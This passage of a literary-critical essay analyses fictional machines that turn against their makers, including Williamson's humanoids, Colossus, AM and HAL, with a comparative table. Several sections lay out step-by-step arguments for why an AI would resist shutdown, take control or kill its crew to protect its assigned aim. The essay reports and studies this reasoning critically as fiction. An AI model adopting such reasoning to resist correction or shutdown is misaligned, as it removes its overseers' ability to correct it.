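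Asimov does refute the idea that a created being must turn on its maker simply because it was made. He describes an industry of robots whose failures have ordinary explanations, and he explains Speedy's so exactly that a reader could have worked it out. That was a real advance on the menacing robots of earlier fiction. It doesn't show that robots would be safe, because the safety comes from a fictional mathematics, and the stories repeatedly show ways round it. One robot weighs the rules wrongly, another follows them without believing that humans made it, and a third persuades sixty-two others to sit still when a man appears to be in danger. In "The Evitable Conflict", the danger lies in the wording of the First Law, which the Machines reinterpret to put humanity ahead of individual humans.

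Byerley finds this horrible. Calvin thinks it may be wonderful, because people were always at the mercy of economic forces they didn't understand, and the Machines at least mean well. Astounding Science Fiction (1947) had already printed a less cheerful story about well-meaning machines, Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands", four months after "Little Lost Robot". Williamson's robots are too thorough in obeying an order to protect people.

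## With Folded Hands (1947): robots that obey too well

The humanoids in Jack Williamson's novelette are small black robots, each with a yellow plate on its chest that reads "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm." They call this the Prime Directive, and they follow it until people have nothing left to do. Astounding Science Fiction revealed the ending in a line under the title: "To serve and obey mankind was good; to protect—was to destroy!"

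### The free trial

Underhill sells household androids in Two Rivers and owes the bank money. His own android splashes the soup and clears dinner away before anyone has eaten it. One afternoon he finds a gleaming showroom on a lot that was recently vacant. The humanoid inside greets him by name, offers a free trial with no payment down, and gives him a booklet in which a woman leaves her stove, her typewriter and her factory machine to a robot and goes off to enjoy herself.

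The next morning a humanoid is waiting in his office with a form that would hand his property to the Humanoid Institute in exchange for service. When he refuses, it tells him he has "no choice, really". It doesn't threaten him because it doesn't need to. One of his three salesmen quits because a humanoid has told him he doesn't have to work any more. A customer wants a refund on an android she bought the week before. The bank, which has just received a large deposit from the Institute, cuts off his credit.

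Driving home in a rage, Underhill runs a red light, and a humanoid helping the police catches up with him. It lets him go unpunished, asks him to drive safely until every car has a humanoid driver, and adds that police won't be needed once every human being is "completely supervised".

When Underhill comes home, a humanoid opens the kitchen door and reaches for his hat. He had mended the screen on that door the evening before, because he enjoys working with his hands. The humanoids soon take away his tools, since he could hurt himself. His wife, Aurora, can no longer cook, because kitchens have knives and hot stoves. The remodelled house has doors that only humanoids can open. His daughter Gay, who was going to be a great musician, gives up because the humanoids play better than she ever will.

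People who are still unhappy have an operation. Troynovant's *Perfect Servants* describes it as brain surgery that removes the impulse to rebel and even the memory of rebellion. At the end, after visiting a man who had the operation, Underhill assures the humanoid driving him home that he is perfectly happy. He sits with folded hands because there is nothing left for them to do.

### An order with no end

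Nothing the humanoids do requires resentment or a wish for power. They take over the town's businesses, but they pay what they owe and use the property only to serve people. The closest any of them comes to showing a feeling is a "scornful-seeming gesture" towards Underhill's androids, and that may be only his impression.

The conflict in this story comes from a given aim carried too far, one of the four causes found in the older tales. Like the apprentice's order to carry water, the order to guard people has no natural end. People who are safe from war can still crash their cars or cut their fingers, so the humanoids keep adding precautions, each going only slightly further than the last. Eventually they treat even the owner's discontent, because it is the only danger left in the house.

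İşler (2018), in *The Role of Science Fiction in Human-Robot Interaction*, discusses the humanoids in a chapter on "single-minded machines", a description that suits them well. She puts the robots of *R.U.R.* in the same chapter, but the description suits them less well because Radius wanted to rule people without having been asked to.

### Why they resist being stopped

Troynovant points out that the Prime Directive, unlike Asimov's Three Laws, does not explicitly include self-preservation. The humanoids protect themselves anyway, for reasons that follow from their orders:

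1. The humanoids must guard people from harm.
2. People who look after themselves come to harm, through wars, accidents and unhappiness.
3. The humanoids prevent this harm better than anyone else could.
4. If someone stopped them or changed their directive, people would lose that protection.
5. Stopping them would therefore expose people to harm.
6. So the humanoids must prevent anyone from stopping them, including the man who invented them.

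None of these steps mentions a wish to survive. A single humanoid would presumably walk into a furnace to save a child, and little would be lost, because every unit is a limb of one brain on a distant planet called Wing IV. That brain has to last because everyone's safety depends on it. The argument needs only an aim that is never finished and a machine clever enough to foresee what would happen without it. Goethe's broom had the first but not the second, and it did not resist the hatchet. (Susan Calvin credits the Machines with similar reasoning in "The Evitable Conflict", three years later.)

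The weakest step is the fifth, which leaves out the harm the humanoids themselves cause. A man who has lost his work, his tools and his say in his own life might be safer overall without the humanoids. The conclusion also conflicts with the directive, since "stop" is an order and the humanoids are supposed to obey. The directive doesn't rank these duties, so the humanoids have to, and they put guarding above obeying. When Underhill shouts "Get out!", the humanoid stands still, tells him he may consult his attorney, puts the form on his desk and only then leaves.

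### Sledge locks himself out

Aurora has taken in a sick old man named Sledge, who says he comes from Wing IV and has been running from the humanoids for nearly fifty years. He later confesses to Underhill that he invented them. He had discovered rhodomagnetism, a fictional force of nature, and his people used it to build weapons that devastated their planet. He made the humanoids to stop people from harming one another. He didn't trust anybody with such powerful machines, so he designed their central brain so that no one could change its directive or shut it down. When he saw what the directive was doing to people, he couldn't change it either.

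The humanoids may defend the brain only because Sledge built in protections for it, which makes the story weaker evidence for the argument above. But his protections don't explain why the humanoids spread to other planets or operate on people who complain. They do these things because they were ordered to guard people. Even without Sledge's protections, the six steps would have given the brain a reason to build its own.

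Sledge's last hope is to destroy the brain from Underhill's garage apartment, 109 light-years away. Williamson prepares for this when Sledge describes his discovery, rhodomagnetism, before dinner. The force acts instantly and weakens in proportion to distance, whereas gravity weakens with the square of the distance. At a hundred times the distance, gravity is ten thousand times weaker, but rhodomagnetism is only a hundred times weaker. Within the story, that makes a weapon with such a range at least conceivable.

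The humanoids hinder Sledge's work before they do anything to him personally. He had planned to live on royalties from his patents, but they have stopped business in the capital, and his lawyers are closing their practice. Underhill, who could use the rent, gives it back to him for the project. They finish the weapon, but it fails against the humanoids' brain, which Sledge had built to withstand human attack. The humanoids then operate on him. He wakes up cheerful and believes that a brain tumour had made him imagine he invented them.

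### Would a better order have helped?

Sledge could have put obedience first in the directive, as a householder would probably want. Underhill would then have kept his tools, and "Get out!" would have worked. But the humanoids would also have fought a war for anyone who ordered one, and Sledge built them to prevent war.

A more promising version would tell the humanoids to protect people only from one another. Underhill could then mend his door, Aurora could cook, and the humanoids would have no reason to operate on people for being unhappy. But much of the takeover would still happen. Underhill endangered other people when he ran the red light, so the humanoids would have a reason to take over the driving. He would also lose his business, because nobody forced his customer to ask for a refund or his salesman to quit. The new wording would prevent the worst of what happens in the house, but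 perhaps not the end of work.

The most useful addition would have been a way for people to change the directive once they saw its effects. Sledge left this out on purpose because he feared, with good reason, what people might do with control of the humanoids. His precaution also meant that nobody could correct his mistake.

### What counts as harm

It is also possible that the directive was adequate and the humanoids misread "harm". Happiness isn't part of the directive, but they tell Underhill they exist to increase "the happiness and safety of mankind", so they evidently count unhappiness as a kind of harm. They also tell him they cannot injure anyone "unless to prevent greater injury to another". This exception might cover Sledge, who attacked the machines that protect everybody else, but it can't cover someone who is miserable and threatens nobody. The humanoids must therefore regard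 brain surgery on such a person as a treatment. Most people would consider losing their memories and their ability to object a serious injury.

So the humanoids do seem to misread the word, even though they notice when a man is unhappy and operate on him because of it. They mistakenly treat his unhappiness as a symptom to cure, when it is evidence that their service is hurting him.

Even if the humanoids understood that boredom and uselessness are harms, people might not be free. The humanoids would guard against those harms too. They could give Underhill a door that needed mending and a hammer that couldn't bruise him. He might be happier, but they would still decide what he was allowed to do.

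### Seen from the kitchen

Williamson tells this story of an interplanetary takeover from the point of view of Underhill, a salesman worried about his loans. His household changes in steps so small that it's hard to say when he should have resisted. It would be odd to fight a robot over a free trial, and foolish to defend running a red light. By the time the humanoids do something he would fight over, they already run the bank, the trucks and the police.

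Butler's machines also took over gradually, as people chose to buy them. In Williamson's story, buyers' choices matter only at the beginning. The free trial is meant to make people glad to sign, but the humanoid has already told Underhill that he can't refuse.

The domestic setting suited *Astounding*. *Doorway Into Time* (Moskowitz, 1966) quotes a preface in which the magazine's editor, John W. Campbell, says that a modern writer's main interest in a new weapon is what it will do to society. Williamson likewise focuses on what a household appliance will do to society.

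Underhill's scepticism makes the story more convincing. He plays a private game with Aurora's lodgers, scoring a point for every impossible thing they say, and Sledge earns a point for the distance to Wing IV and several more for rhodomagnetism. The next morning a humanoid tells Underhill, "You see, we are rhodomagnetic." A reader who shared Underhill's amusement now has to take Sledge seriously, and will probably believe the rest of his story more readily.

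But Underhill is a biased witness. He sells the product that the humanoids make obsolete, and he dislikes them as competitors before he has any other reason to. He also sees only one town, Two Rivers, where nobody can check the humanoids' claim that they have ended unhappiness on many planets. And he says little about what people gain. On the evening before the humanoids arrive, Aurora is carrying sheets to the garage apartment for a lodger who can't pay, and she could reasonably want help.

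### What Williamson said about it

Williamson told the critic Larry McCaffery in the 1980s that he wrote the story just after the Second World War, in the shadow of the atomic bomb, when it seemed that inventions made with the best intentions might prove disastrous (*An Interview with Jack Williamson*, McCaffery 1991). The idea came from an unfinished story about an astronaut whose robot companion could survive conditions that would hurt him. In his notes, Williamson wrote that "the perfect machine would prove to be perfectly destructive".

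Only much later did Williamson recognise a third source for the story, his early childhood. He spent his first three years on an isolated ranch in the mountains of Mexico, in a house with a mud floor and curtains for doors. His mother was afraid of scorpions and mountain lions, so she kept him in a crib long after he needed to get out and crawl. He felt trapped by people he "couldn't hate" because he loved them, and he believed that this feeling gave the story its emotional force.

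The comparison with a mother explains the humanoids better than the bomb does, since Underhill's trouble is that they look after him, not that they blow anything up. It still deserves some caution. McCaffery suggested it first, and Williamson, who had spent two years in psychoanalysis and called himself a Freudian, was likely to look for causes in childhood. Underhill can't outgrow the humanoids as a child outgrows a crib, but the comparison also makes their side of the argument easier to see, because there really were scorpions on the floor.

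The Libertarian Futurist Society gave the story its Hall of Fame award in 2018 as a pro-freedom work. *Robots, liberty and the tyranny of "benevolence"*, Stoddard's appreciation written for the society, presents the story as an example of how science fiction stories comment on earlier ones. Williamson's own politics were less straightforward, since he called himself an individualist but also told McCaffery that total freedom can be as hazardous as total control.

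### The sequel

Williamson continued the story in *The Humanoids*, which *Astounding* serialised in 1948 and which appeared as a book the next year. The inventor is now called Warren Mansfield, and the people who resist the humanoids have psychic powers. Campbell had no part in planning the novelette, but he suggested these powers for the sequel because he was interested in Joseph Rhine's experiments with them at Duke University. Williamson read Rhine and was half convinced for a few days.

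Psychic powers offer people a way round the humanoids' defences that engineering did not. But Williamson began the book partly convinced that nothing could ever destroy perfect machines. He told McCaffery that he planned for the humanoids to acquire the powers themselves and brainwash everyone with them. The ending was to be a tragedy told from the viewpoint of people brainwashed into thinking they were happy.

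Williamson saw reviews from about fifty newspapers and said no two interpreted the ending the same way. According to Kirkus Reviews' *The Humanoids*, a review of a 1996 edition that includes both works, the novel "puts a more hopeful complexion on matters".

In the novelette, Underhill knew Sledge before the operation and can see what the old man has lost. A reader who hears only from the converted can't tell whether the humanoids improved their lives or altered their minds, because they would call themselves happy either way.

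## Colossus, AM and HAL (1966–1968): computers in command

In three stories from the late 1960s, people connect a computer to nuclear missiles, armies or a spaceship's air supply before the conflict starts. The computers have no hands and cannot move, but they don't need to seize anything. Williamson's humanoids, by contrast, had to take control of the bank, the trucks and the police before they could overrule everybody in Two Rivers.

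Giving a computer control in advance makes it easier to explain how it could defeat humans. Čapek's robots needed years as soldiers before they could plausibly win a war, whereas a computer that controls the missiles already has most of the power it needs. But readers have to believe that sensible people would give a machine such powers and keep no easy way to take them back.

### What Colossus was given and what it took

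In *Colossus* (1966), by the British writer D. F. Jones, a scientist named Charles Forbin helps to build a computer that coordinates the defences of the western world. Kirkus Reviews quotes the President's happy announcement that since eight o'clock that morning this defence "has been the responsibility of a machine". Once Colossus is running, no human being can touch it, let alone turn it off. (EBSCO's *The Colossus Trilogy* dates the action to the later twenty-second century, but the politics belong to the Cold War.)

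There is some sense in sealing the machine. A threat to retaliate deters an enemy only if he believes it, and a spy, a mutineer or a frightened President could use any switch left within the President's reach. Removing the switch eliminates that weakness, but also the only way to correct a mistake. Sledge had reasoned the same way about the brain on Wing IV.

The Soviet Union then announces a similar computer, Guardian, and Colossus asks to communicate with it. The summary in Hachette's *Colossus* stresses that it asks, because the computer Forbin built shouldn't be able to ask for anything. But the request is weak evidence of a will, because Colossus's job is to assess threats and it lacks information about the largest one on Earth, which it has just learned of. The two governments allow the link, then cut it because they are frightened by how fast the computers are exchanging ideas. The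 computers launch missiles until the governments restore the link.

The powers of Colossus therefore came to it in three ways:

- Its makers gave it the missiles and a shell that keeps people out.
- The two governments granted the link with Guardian when it asked.
- It took only their obedience, by threatening to use the missiles.

The last easy chance to stop Colossus was before eight o'clock on the first morning. Forbin already had misgivings about side effects, according to Kirkus Reviews, but the President thought the machine's chief merit was that it had no off switch. Refusing the link later might have delayed the takeover, but Colossus would still have controlled the missiles.

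The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Colossus, the Forbin Project*, an entry on the film of the novel, says that the computer "develops ambitions of its own". Most of what it does also follows from its assignment:

1. Colossus must prevent an attack.
2. Guardian could launch one, so Colossus needs to know what Guardian will do.
3. The link provides that knowledge and lets the two machines coordinate.
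4. People can cut the link or disarm the missiles, and either would bring the danger back.
5. Colossus must therefore stop people from interfering, and missiles are the means it has.

The third step is doubtful. A loyal defence computer would use the link to spy on Guardian or defeat it, but Colossus joins forces with it against both governments. It must be serving peace in general, which is more than its makers asked for when they put it in charge of one side's defence. It must also judge that avoiding a war justifies the deaths it causes, much as Asimov's Machines accepted a few ruined careers. On this reading, the conflict arises because Colossus carries the aim it was given too far. EBSCO reports that at the end of Jones's trilogy Colossus remains the guardian of humanity until people learn to guard themselves, which supports this reading. But Jones wrote the two sequels in the 1970s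 and may have changed his mind.

### Why AM hates the people who built it

In Harlan Ellison's short story *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream*, published in *IF: Worlds of Science Fiction* in March 1967, a computer acts out of hatred. The United States, the Soviet Union and China each build an Allied Mastercomputer, or AM, to manage weapons and troops in a world war. One of the computers becomes conscious, absorbs the other two and kills nearly everybody. When the story opens, 109 years later, it is keeping four men and one woman alive underground so that it can torture them. It no longer uses "AM" as an abbreviation, and the name now refers to "I think, therefore I am."

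Ted, one of the five, says AM hates people because they accidentally gave it a mind but nothing to do with it. As a machine, AM "could not wander, he could not wonder, he could not belong". In *Manacle-Forged Minds*, a comparison of AM and HAL, Ower interprets this as the misery of a pure intellect that can observe and manipulate the world but never join it, and that knows who made it that way. He thinks AM envies people their bodies, their love for each other and above all their ability to die.

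Ted's explanation fits poorly with the facts of the story. AM causes earthquakes, builds a monstrous bird out of old myths, reshapes a scientist into something like an ape and keeps people alive for a century, yet Ellison never says why it can't make itself a body that could wander. Ted also says that all machines have an innate loathing for the soft creatures who build them. If that were true, AM would have hated people even if it had been free, so its imprisonment would not explain its hatred. Ower avoids this contradiction by treating the loathing as envy in disguise.

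Ted is also an unreliable witness. He insists that AM has never altered his mind, but he believes that the other four hate him, and he shows other signs of paranoia. He works out his theory after a dream in which AM stands over a hole in his brain and talks to him, so AM could have put the theory in his mind.

AM may not have needed hatred to kill humanity. Each of the three computers had orders to destroy the other two countries or their allies, so once they merged, the combined machine had orders to destroy nearly everyone. Only its treatment of the five survivors requires another motive, since no war plan would call for keeping them alive and feeding them filth. AM began with aims it was given, and its own agenda developed, or at least became visible, later.

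Ellison leaves out the moment when someone could have stopped AM. It must have come during the war, before the computers merged. The premise suggests that everyone missed it because nobody intended the machine to wake up, so nobody was watching for it, and because a country that switched off its own computer would have lost its defence against the other two. By the time of the story, the captives can only escape by dying. In the ice caves, Ted and Ellen kill the other three, and then Ted kills Ellen. AM cannot revive them, so it turns Ted into a soft, mouthless lump that cannot harm itself.

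### HAL's conflicting duties

HAL is the shipboard computer of the *Discovery* in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, a novel by Arthur C. Clarke and a film by Stanley Kubrick. In the novel, the ship is on its way to Saturn with David Bowman and Frank Poole awake and three colleagues in hibernation. HAL and the three sleepers know the real purpose of the voyage, which is to follow a signal from an alien object found on the Moon. The planners kept this from Bowman and Poole, who would be giving television interviews, because they feared panic at home.

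HAL's makers designed it to process information truthfully, then ordered it to deceive the men it works with, and it cannot reconcile the two duties. Clarke's narrator reports that this conflict gave HAL a feeling like guilt, and that the radio link over which controllers on Earth monitored its performance came to seem like the voice of a conscience. HAL predicts that the unit that keeps the antenna pointed at Earth will fail. Poole replaces the unit, but tests find nothing wrong with the original. Mission Control suspects HAL and says it may have to disconnect the computer temporarily.

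HAL has never been unconscious and, in the narrator's words, "did not know that one could wake again". It therefore mistakes disconnection for death and decides to protect itself. Ower blames the designers for never telling HAL that disconnection is reversible. But Mission Control had said "temporarily" in a message that HAL heard, so HAL either did not understand the word or did not believe it.

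The order of events helps separate the effects of HAL's secret from those of the fear of disconnection. HAL made the first false prediction before anyone had mentioned disconnection, so the secret can explain it but fear cannot. The antenna loses contact with Earth later, during the message that orders the crew to disconnect HAL, and guilt alone is unlikely to explain that timing. Mission Control's chief programmer later attributes the attack on the radio link to guilt, and Bowman likes to think that HAL never intended to kill Poole and was only trying to destroy the evidence of a lie. Bowman's view is charitable, since tests had already found no fault in the first unit, and HAL goes on to kill three sleeping men who held no evidence.

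Clarke supports the secrecy explanation by having one of the HAL 9000s on Earth develop an identical psychosis. This is good evidence that the fault lay in the orders rather than in one defective machine, but only if the computer on Earth was keeping the same secret, and Clarke doesn't say in the novel whether it was.

### The last chance to switch HAL off

HAL, unlike Colossus, can be partly shut down. Its higher functions are in removable blocks behind an unlocked door, and Bowman's training included a discussion of how to remove them. Mission Control had also found that it could run the ship from Earth at this stage of the mission. The crew could have disconnected HAL any time after the first false alarm, when everyone on board was still alive.

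Bowman and Poole miss the chance partly out of politeness. They know that HAL hears everything, and they discuss the subject only indirectly because they regard HAL as a colleague and don't want to embarrass it. Mission Control wants to run more tests first. Then the antenna swings away from Earth, HAL announces that the unit has failed as predicted, and the two men apologise.

The apology is Bowman and Poole's worst mistake, because HAL operates the motors that aim the antenna and could make its own prediction come true. Bowman notices that a "spurious control signal" is throwing the dish off target, but he doesn't ask where the signal comes from. He and Poole treat the failure as proof that HAL was right, although HAL was the most likely cause. When Poole goes outside to change the unit again, he follows the standard safety rule of putting his small craft, or pod, under HAL's control, and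 HAL drives it into him.

Bowman then decides to wake the sleepers and demands control of their hibernation units. HAL cites a rule that the computer must take command if the crew are dead or incapacitated, and declares Bowman too upset to exercise authority. The planners meant the rule as a safeguard, but they let HAL judge whether the crew was fit, and HAL could also meet the condition by killing them. HAL gives in when Bowman threatens to disconnect it, then opens both airlock doors and lets the air out of the ship.

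### What Kubrick's film leaves open

The film, whose ship is bound for Jupiter, keeps the false alarm and the deaths but changes how they happen and removes the explanation.

| | Novel | Film |
|---|---|---|
| The crew's doubts about HAL | They hint at them in its hearing | They talk in a sealed pod, and HAL reads their lips |
| The sleepers' deaths | HAL opens the airlock doors | HAL turns off their life support |
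| Bowman's survival | He reaches an emergency shelter | HAL locks him out, and he gets in through an airlock without a helmet |
| HAL's motive | The narrator states it | Nobody states it, apart from HAL |

In the film, the two men miss their chance to stop HAL when they talk in the pod. They agree to disconnect it if it proves to be wrong, but they first want to put the original unit back and see whether it fails. This is fair to HAL, but the delay gives it time to act.

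Viewers can piece together the novel's explanation. HAL asks Bowman whether he has doubts about the mission and reports the fault moments later, as if the conversation had disturbed it. After the disconnection, a recorded briefing, part of which Shmoop reprints, reveals that HAL knew about the alien object all along. But nobody in the film connects the secret with the murders. The false alarm could also be a simple error, and HAL could have killed the crew because it would not admit the error or because they meant to disconnect it. HAL itself tells Bowman that the mission is too important for him to jeopardise.

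The novel is good evidence that Clarke and Kubrick had an explanation for HAL's behavior, but Kubrick left it out of the film, so the film does not depend on it. In his sequel, *2010*, Clarke recalls that they developed the novel and the film side by side, and that he sometimes revised his manuscript after watching footage based on an earlier draft.

### How much a machine has to feel

Colossus needs the fewest assumptions about machine feeling. It has an assignment, it can foresee what would interfere with the assignment, and it has missiles. According to Worlds Without End's *Colossus*, its designers deliberately made it unable to understand emotion so that it would decide faster. The same page says that this is what makes it lethal, which is only half right. A lack of sympathy explains why nothing restrains Colossus, but its orders explain what it is trying to do. (Williamson's humanoids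 had already resisted shutdown for the sake of the people they served.)

The film's HAL comes close to this if viewers accept the reason it gives Bowman. A computer that must complete a mission has a reason to prevent its own disconnection, whether or not it fears anything. That reason doesn't explain the false alarm, but an ordinary malfunction would.

Guilt and fear explain much of what HAL does in the novel, though one could rewrite the plot with less of them. In such a version, HAL must not deceive the crew, must keep the secret from Bowman and Poole, and must finish the mission. It can do all three if the two men are dead. This requires no guilt, but it doesn't explain why HAL kills the hibernating crew members, who already knew the secret, unless HAL expects them to help Bowman disconnect it. HAL could also have waited, since the planners meant to tell both men the truth as the ship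 approached Saturn. Clarke's guilt-ridden HAL is more believable here, because guilt can make someone unable to wait.

Of the three computers, AM needs by far the most emotion for its story to work. It must suffer from its limits, envy people who don't share them, blame its makers and enjoy revenge for more than a century. Without those feelings, AM would still massacre people but would keep no captives, so there would be no story.

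### Calm voices and a slow disconnection

HAL speaks in the same pleasant tone whether it is reporting a fault, discussing a murder or begging for its life. After Poole's death in the novel, it remarks that this is "too bad" and, five seconds later, that he was an excellent crew member. People usually judge danger partly by tone, but Bowman cannot do this with HAL. The unchanging tone is frightening because readers imagine the malice themselves, as Goethe's apprentice did with his broom, although HAL, unlike the broom, has killed someone.

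Clarke shows small lapses in HAL's calm. HAL has begun to clear its throat electronically before unexpected announcements, and it hesitates when Bowman asks whether something is bothering it. Ower interprets these pauses as embarrassment and guilt, but HAL may equally need the time to find an answer that won't give it away.

AM shouts its hatred in a speech that Scientific American's *Neuroscience in Fiction* quotes in its original capitals. It says that it contains 387.44 million miles of printed circuits, and that the word "hate" engraved on every nanoangstrom of them would not equal a billionth of what it feels. A machine would state its feelings in figures, and the decimal places make the hatred sound as if AM had measured it. The calculation itself is meaningless, because a nanoangstrom is far smaller than an atom.

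In the film of Jones's novel, Colossus broadcasts to the whole world, offering a peace of plenty if people obey and a peace of "unburied death" if they don't. Shelley's creature also combined an offer with a threat, but Victor had to decide whether to trust its promise. Colossus has already fired missiles, so its listeners can believe the threat without trusting Colossus. The broadcast also mirrors the speech at the beginning of the film, in which the President told the world that a machine was now responsible for its safety, by explaining what that responsibility involves.

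The disconnection scene in *2001* does the most to persuade an audience that a machine has feelings. Bowman pulls out HAL's memory blocks one at a time while HAL asks him to stop. In the novel, HAL warns him, "I will become childish". It recites facts, gets its sums wrong and sings "Daisy", which its first instructor taught it. Finally, it greets that instructor as if for its first lesson. In the film, it also calmly tells Bowman that it is afraid and can feel its mind going. Many viewers feel sorry for HAL even though it has killed four men.

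HAL's decline shows that its abilities depended on the blocks and that its oldest memories lasted longest, but a machine without feelings could fail in the same order. Its pleas are no better as evidence of feeling, because HAL has an obvious reason to make them. In the film it admits to "some very poor decisions" and promises that its work will return to normal, which Shmoop reads as a willingness to say anything. In the novel, Bowman briefly wonders whether HAL can feel pain and decides that it probably can't, because surgeons can operate on a human brain without anaesthetic. This reasoning addresses only pain, and HAL was complaining about losing its mind. A moment later Bowman thinks of HAL as the only other conscious creature within reach, but he keeps pulling out the blocks.

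## Where the agenda comes from, and how each story argues for it

Bowman never learns whether HAL can feel, and much of the plot of *2001* would work either way. But without feelings, Frankenstein's creature would have no grievance to describe on the glacier. The table compares eleven works on this point and three others. A being counts as needing feelings if the main harm would not happen with a version of it that had aims and could foresee consequences but felt nothing.

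| Work | Source of the conflict | Does the being need feelings? | Last chance to prevent it | Main narrative device |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Frankenstein* (1818) | Rejection by its maker and nearly everyone else | Yes | At the De Laceys' cottage, before Felix beats it | Testimony by the creature |
| "The Bell-Tower" (1855) | A good order, with the maker in the way | No | Just before one o'clock | Uncertain witnesses |
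| Butler's letter and *Erewhon* (1863–1872) | Selection by buyers, then dependence | No | While people can still live without the machines | Embedded treatise |
| "Moxon's Master" (1899) | Temper, a breakdown or a hidden man | Only if the cause is temper | After the scuffle, before the last game | Uncertain witness |
| *R.U.R.* (1920) | A few altered robots that want to rule, and millions that obey them | Probably, for the leaders | Before the robots organise at Le Havre | Besieged debate |
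| "I, Robot" (1939) | People's fear of robots | No | After Dr. Link's death, before the hunt | Testimony by the robot |
| Asimov's robot stories (1940–1950) | Rules with the wrong weights, wording or gaps | No, unless Calvin is right about resentment | Usually after the trouble starts, by changing the situation or the order | Rule puzzle |
| "With Folded Hands" (1947) | An order to guard people, with no limit | No | Before Sledge seals the central brain | A sceptic's view from home |
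| *Colossus* (1966) | An order to prevent attack, backed by missiles | No | Before the President hands over control | Public broadcasts |
| "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967) | War orders, then hatred of its own limits | For the torture, but not for the massacre | Before the three computers merge | Testimony by a captive |
| *2001* (1968) | Orders to be truthful and to deceive, then the threat of disconnection | Some in the novel, perhaps none in the film | After the first false alarm | A calm voice and a slow disconnection |

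Some of these entries could be argued either way. Victor could still have saved Clerval and Elizabeth long after Felix beat the creature with a stick. In *R.U.R.*, births had already stopped, so humanity might have died out even if the robots had never organised at Le Havre.

The last chance to act safely comes at very different times in these stories. Sledge, the President and the governments that built AM could have acted safely only before their machines had done anything wrong. Moxon, the robot factory's managers and the crew of the *Discovery* all had a warning, but they found a harmless explanation for it or put off acting on it.

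### Five sources of conflict

It is more useful to sort these works by what turns the created being against its makers than by what the being is made of. Siglé (2021), in *From monsters to mediators*, a dissertation on early robot fiction, points out that Čapek's robots come from vats of synthetic material and look exactly like people, yet are famous as robots rather than androids. Siglé argues that such labels reveal little about what a character does in its story. Five causes cover all of the works except Binder's, where frightened people start the trouble.

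Mistreatment explains why the creature turns on Victor in *Frankenstein* and, if Ted is right, why AM hates humans. This explanation depends almost entirely on the created being having feelings. A machine with a task to finish might defend itself against a man with a stick, because damage would stop it from working. But it would have no reason to strangle William, because killing him achieves nothing except hurting Victor.

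In *R.U.R.*, Gall confesses that he caused the revolt by deliberately giving the robots feelings. A maker can get some of the practical benefits of feelings without adding them. Gall's pain nerves protect robots from damage, and the Third Law does the same for Speedy, although nobody suggests that the gas hurts him. Radius later says that the robots were copying human history when they revolted. If so, the revolt didn't require feelings either, because a robot could copy a massacre as accurately as it copies an encyclopedia.

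Kanta Dihal, a scholar of AI in fiction, argues that makers can hardly avoid the risk of their machines turning against them. According to the summary of Dihal's lecture for Cambridge's Institute of Continuing Education, the qualities that machines would need to fulfil our hopes would also let them choose not to. This argument depends on what the maker hopes for. It fits Helena, who wanted robots to understand people, but not Domin, who wanted cheap labour and got it from robots like Sulla, who had no preferences.

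Selection and dependence don't require the machine to feel anything. Butler's buyers want better engines and Busman's customers want more robots, and those wants are enough to make people dependent on the machines.

Conflicting or badly worded instructions are the most common cause in the table. Examples include HAL's two duties, the humanoids' directive and the rules that trap Speedy. Greater intelligence could help in some cases but make others worse. A cleverer bell-ringer would have noticed that Bannadonna's head was in the way, and a cleverer Speedy might have asked what the selenium was for. But the humanoids do harm because they already look ahead, so greater intelligence would only make them harder to stop.

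Giving a machine power in advance leads to conflict only in combination with another cause, usually a bad instruction. If Colossus had wanted exactly what the President wanted, its missiles would have been no more dangerous than his. When a machine and its makers disagree, its control of weapons or air makes the disagreement deadly and can leave no time to correct a mistake. This also doesn't require the machine to have feelings.

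### If machines felt nothing

If robots have no feelings, most conflicts caused by mistreatment or added feelings disappear, except those that arise from self-defence or imitation. Dependence, faulty instructions and misplaced power remain as dangerous as before.

But most of the surviving machines, from Speedy to Colossus, pursue aims that people gave them, and Butler's have no aims at all. These works give good reasons to worry about what people ask machines to do, but they don't show a machine wanting something for itself.

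Two cases come closer. Cutie's reasons for serving the Energy Converter would hold just as well if he felt nothing, and selection would favour those of Alfred Marshall's self-copying machines that persisted, whether or not they cared about persisting. But Cutie still does his job, and Marshall's paper has no plot in which the machines fight anyone.

These works mostly explain a created being's agenda by giving it feelings. Shelley and Čapek seem to have known that this was a lot to ask readers to believe, since both made their rebels out of living matter. Ellison asks readers to believe more, since his rebel is a computer.

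### What each device can show

A created being's own testimony is the best way to make its motive believable. It can show how one injury led to another, in an order that readers can check. But it leaves out whatever the speaker doesn't know or would rather not mention. Shelley's creature has a harder case to make than Adam Link, because it must explain why it killed people, while he only has to convince readers that he killed nobody. Ellison has AM's victim testify instead, so readers get a first-hand account of the cruelty but only a guess at the reason for it.

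An embedded treatise can make a slow trend plausible. Butler's philosopher covers thousands of years in a few pages, more than any character could witness in a scene. But the form also lets him skip individual decisions. He never has to show a mill owner buying an engine he would rather do without, though his argument about dependence most needs that kind of example.

An uncertain witness lets an author make readers suspect that a machine had a motive without committing to an answer. This works only as long as nobody can examine the machine, so Melville has his sunk at sea and Bierce burns down the house containing his. Readers then can't tell whether the author knew the answer and concealed it or never had one.

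The debate during the siege comes closest to weighing the possible causes of the revolt fairly. It makes several of them plausible at once, and the approaching robots give Čapek a natural reason not to choose between them. But all the speakers assume that the robots hate humans, so the debate can't test that assumption.

A rule puzzle can make a mechanism plausible and sometimes even prove it, as with Speedy's circle. The form leaves out failures that nobody can explain, because a puzzle without a solution would disappoint readers. It also makes the Three Laws look like engineering. Dihal, in the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*, objects to this reading and calls them "a storytelling device".

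Writers tend to present grievances through a speaker, trends through a treatise and faulty rules through an investigation. This makes it hard to tell whether a cause is convincing or only well presented, but it helps to imagine the same cause presented through a different device.

If Speedy told the story of "Runaround", he could say that two men sent him towards a gas that corrodes iron without explaining why, and that when he hesitated, they threw acid to make more of it. Everything in that account comes from the story, but it makes the men sound cruel. If Powell and Donovan investigated the revolt in *R.U.R.*, they would trace it to a change Gall had made to the robots' bodies without telling his colleagues. They would recommend that the factory reverse the change, and the revolt would look like the result of a manufacturing fault.

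In both cases, the blame shifts without any change in the facts. The exchange has limits, though. Speedy's complaint would explain his resentment if he felt any, but it can't make him feel it. And no engineering fault would plausibly lead an otherwise indifferent machine to torture five people for 109 years.

### The author chooses the outcome

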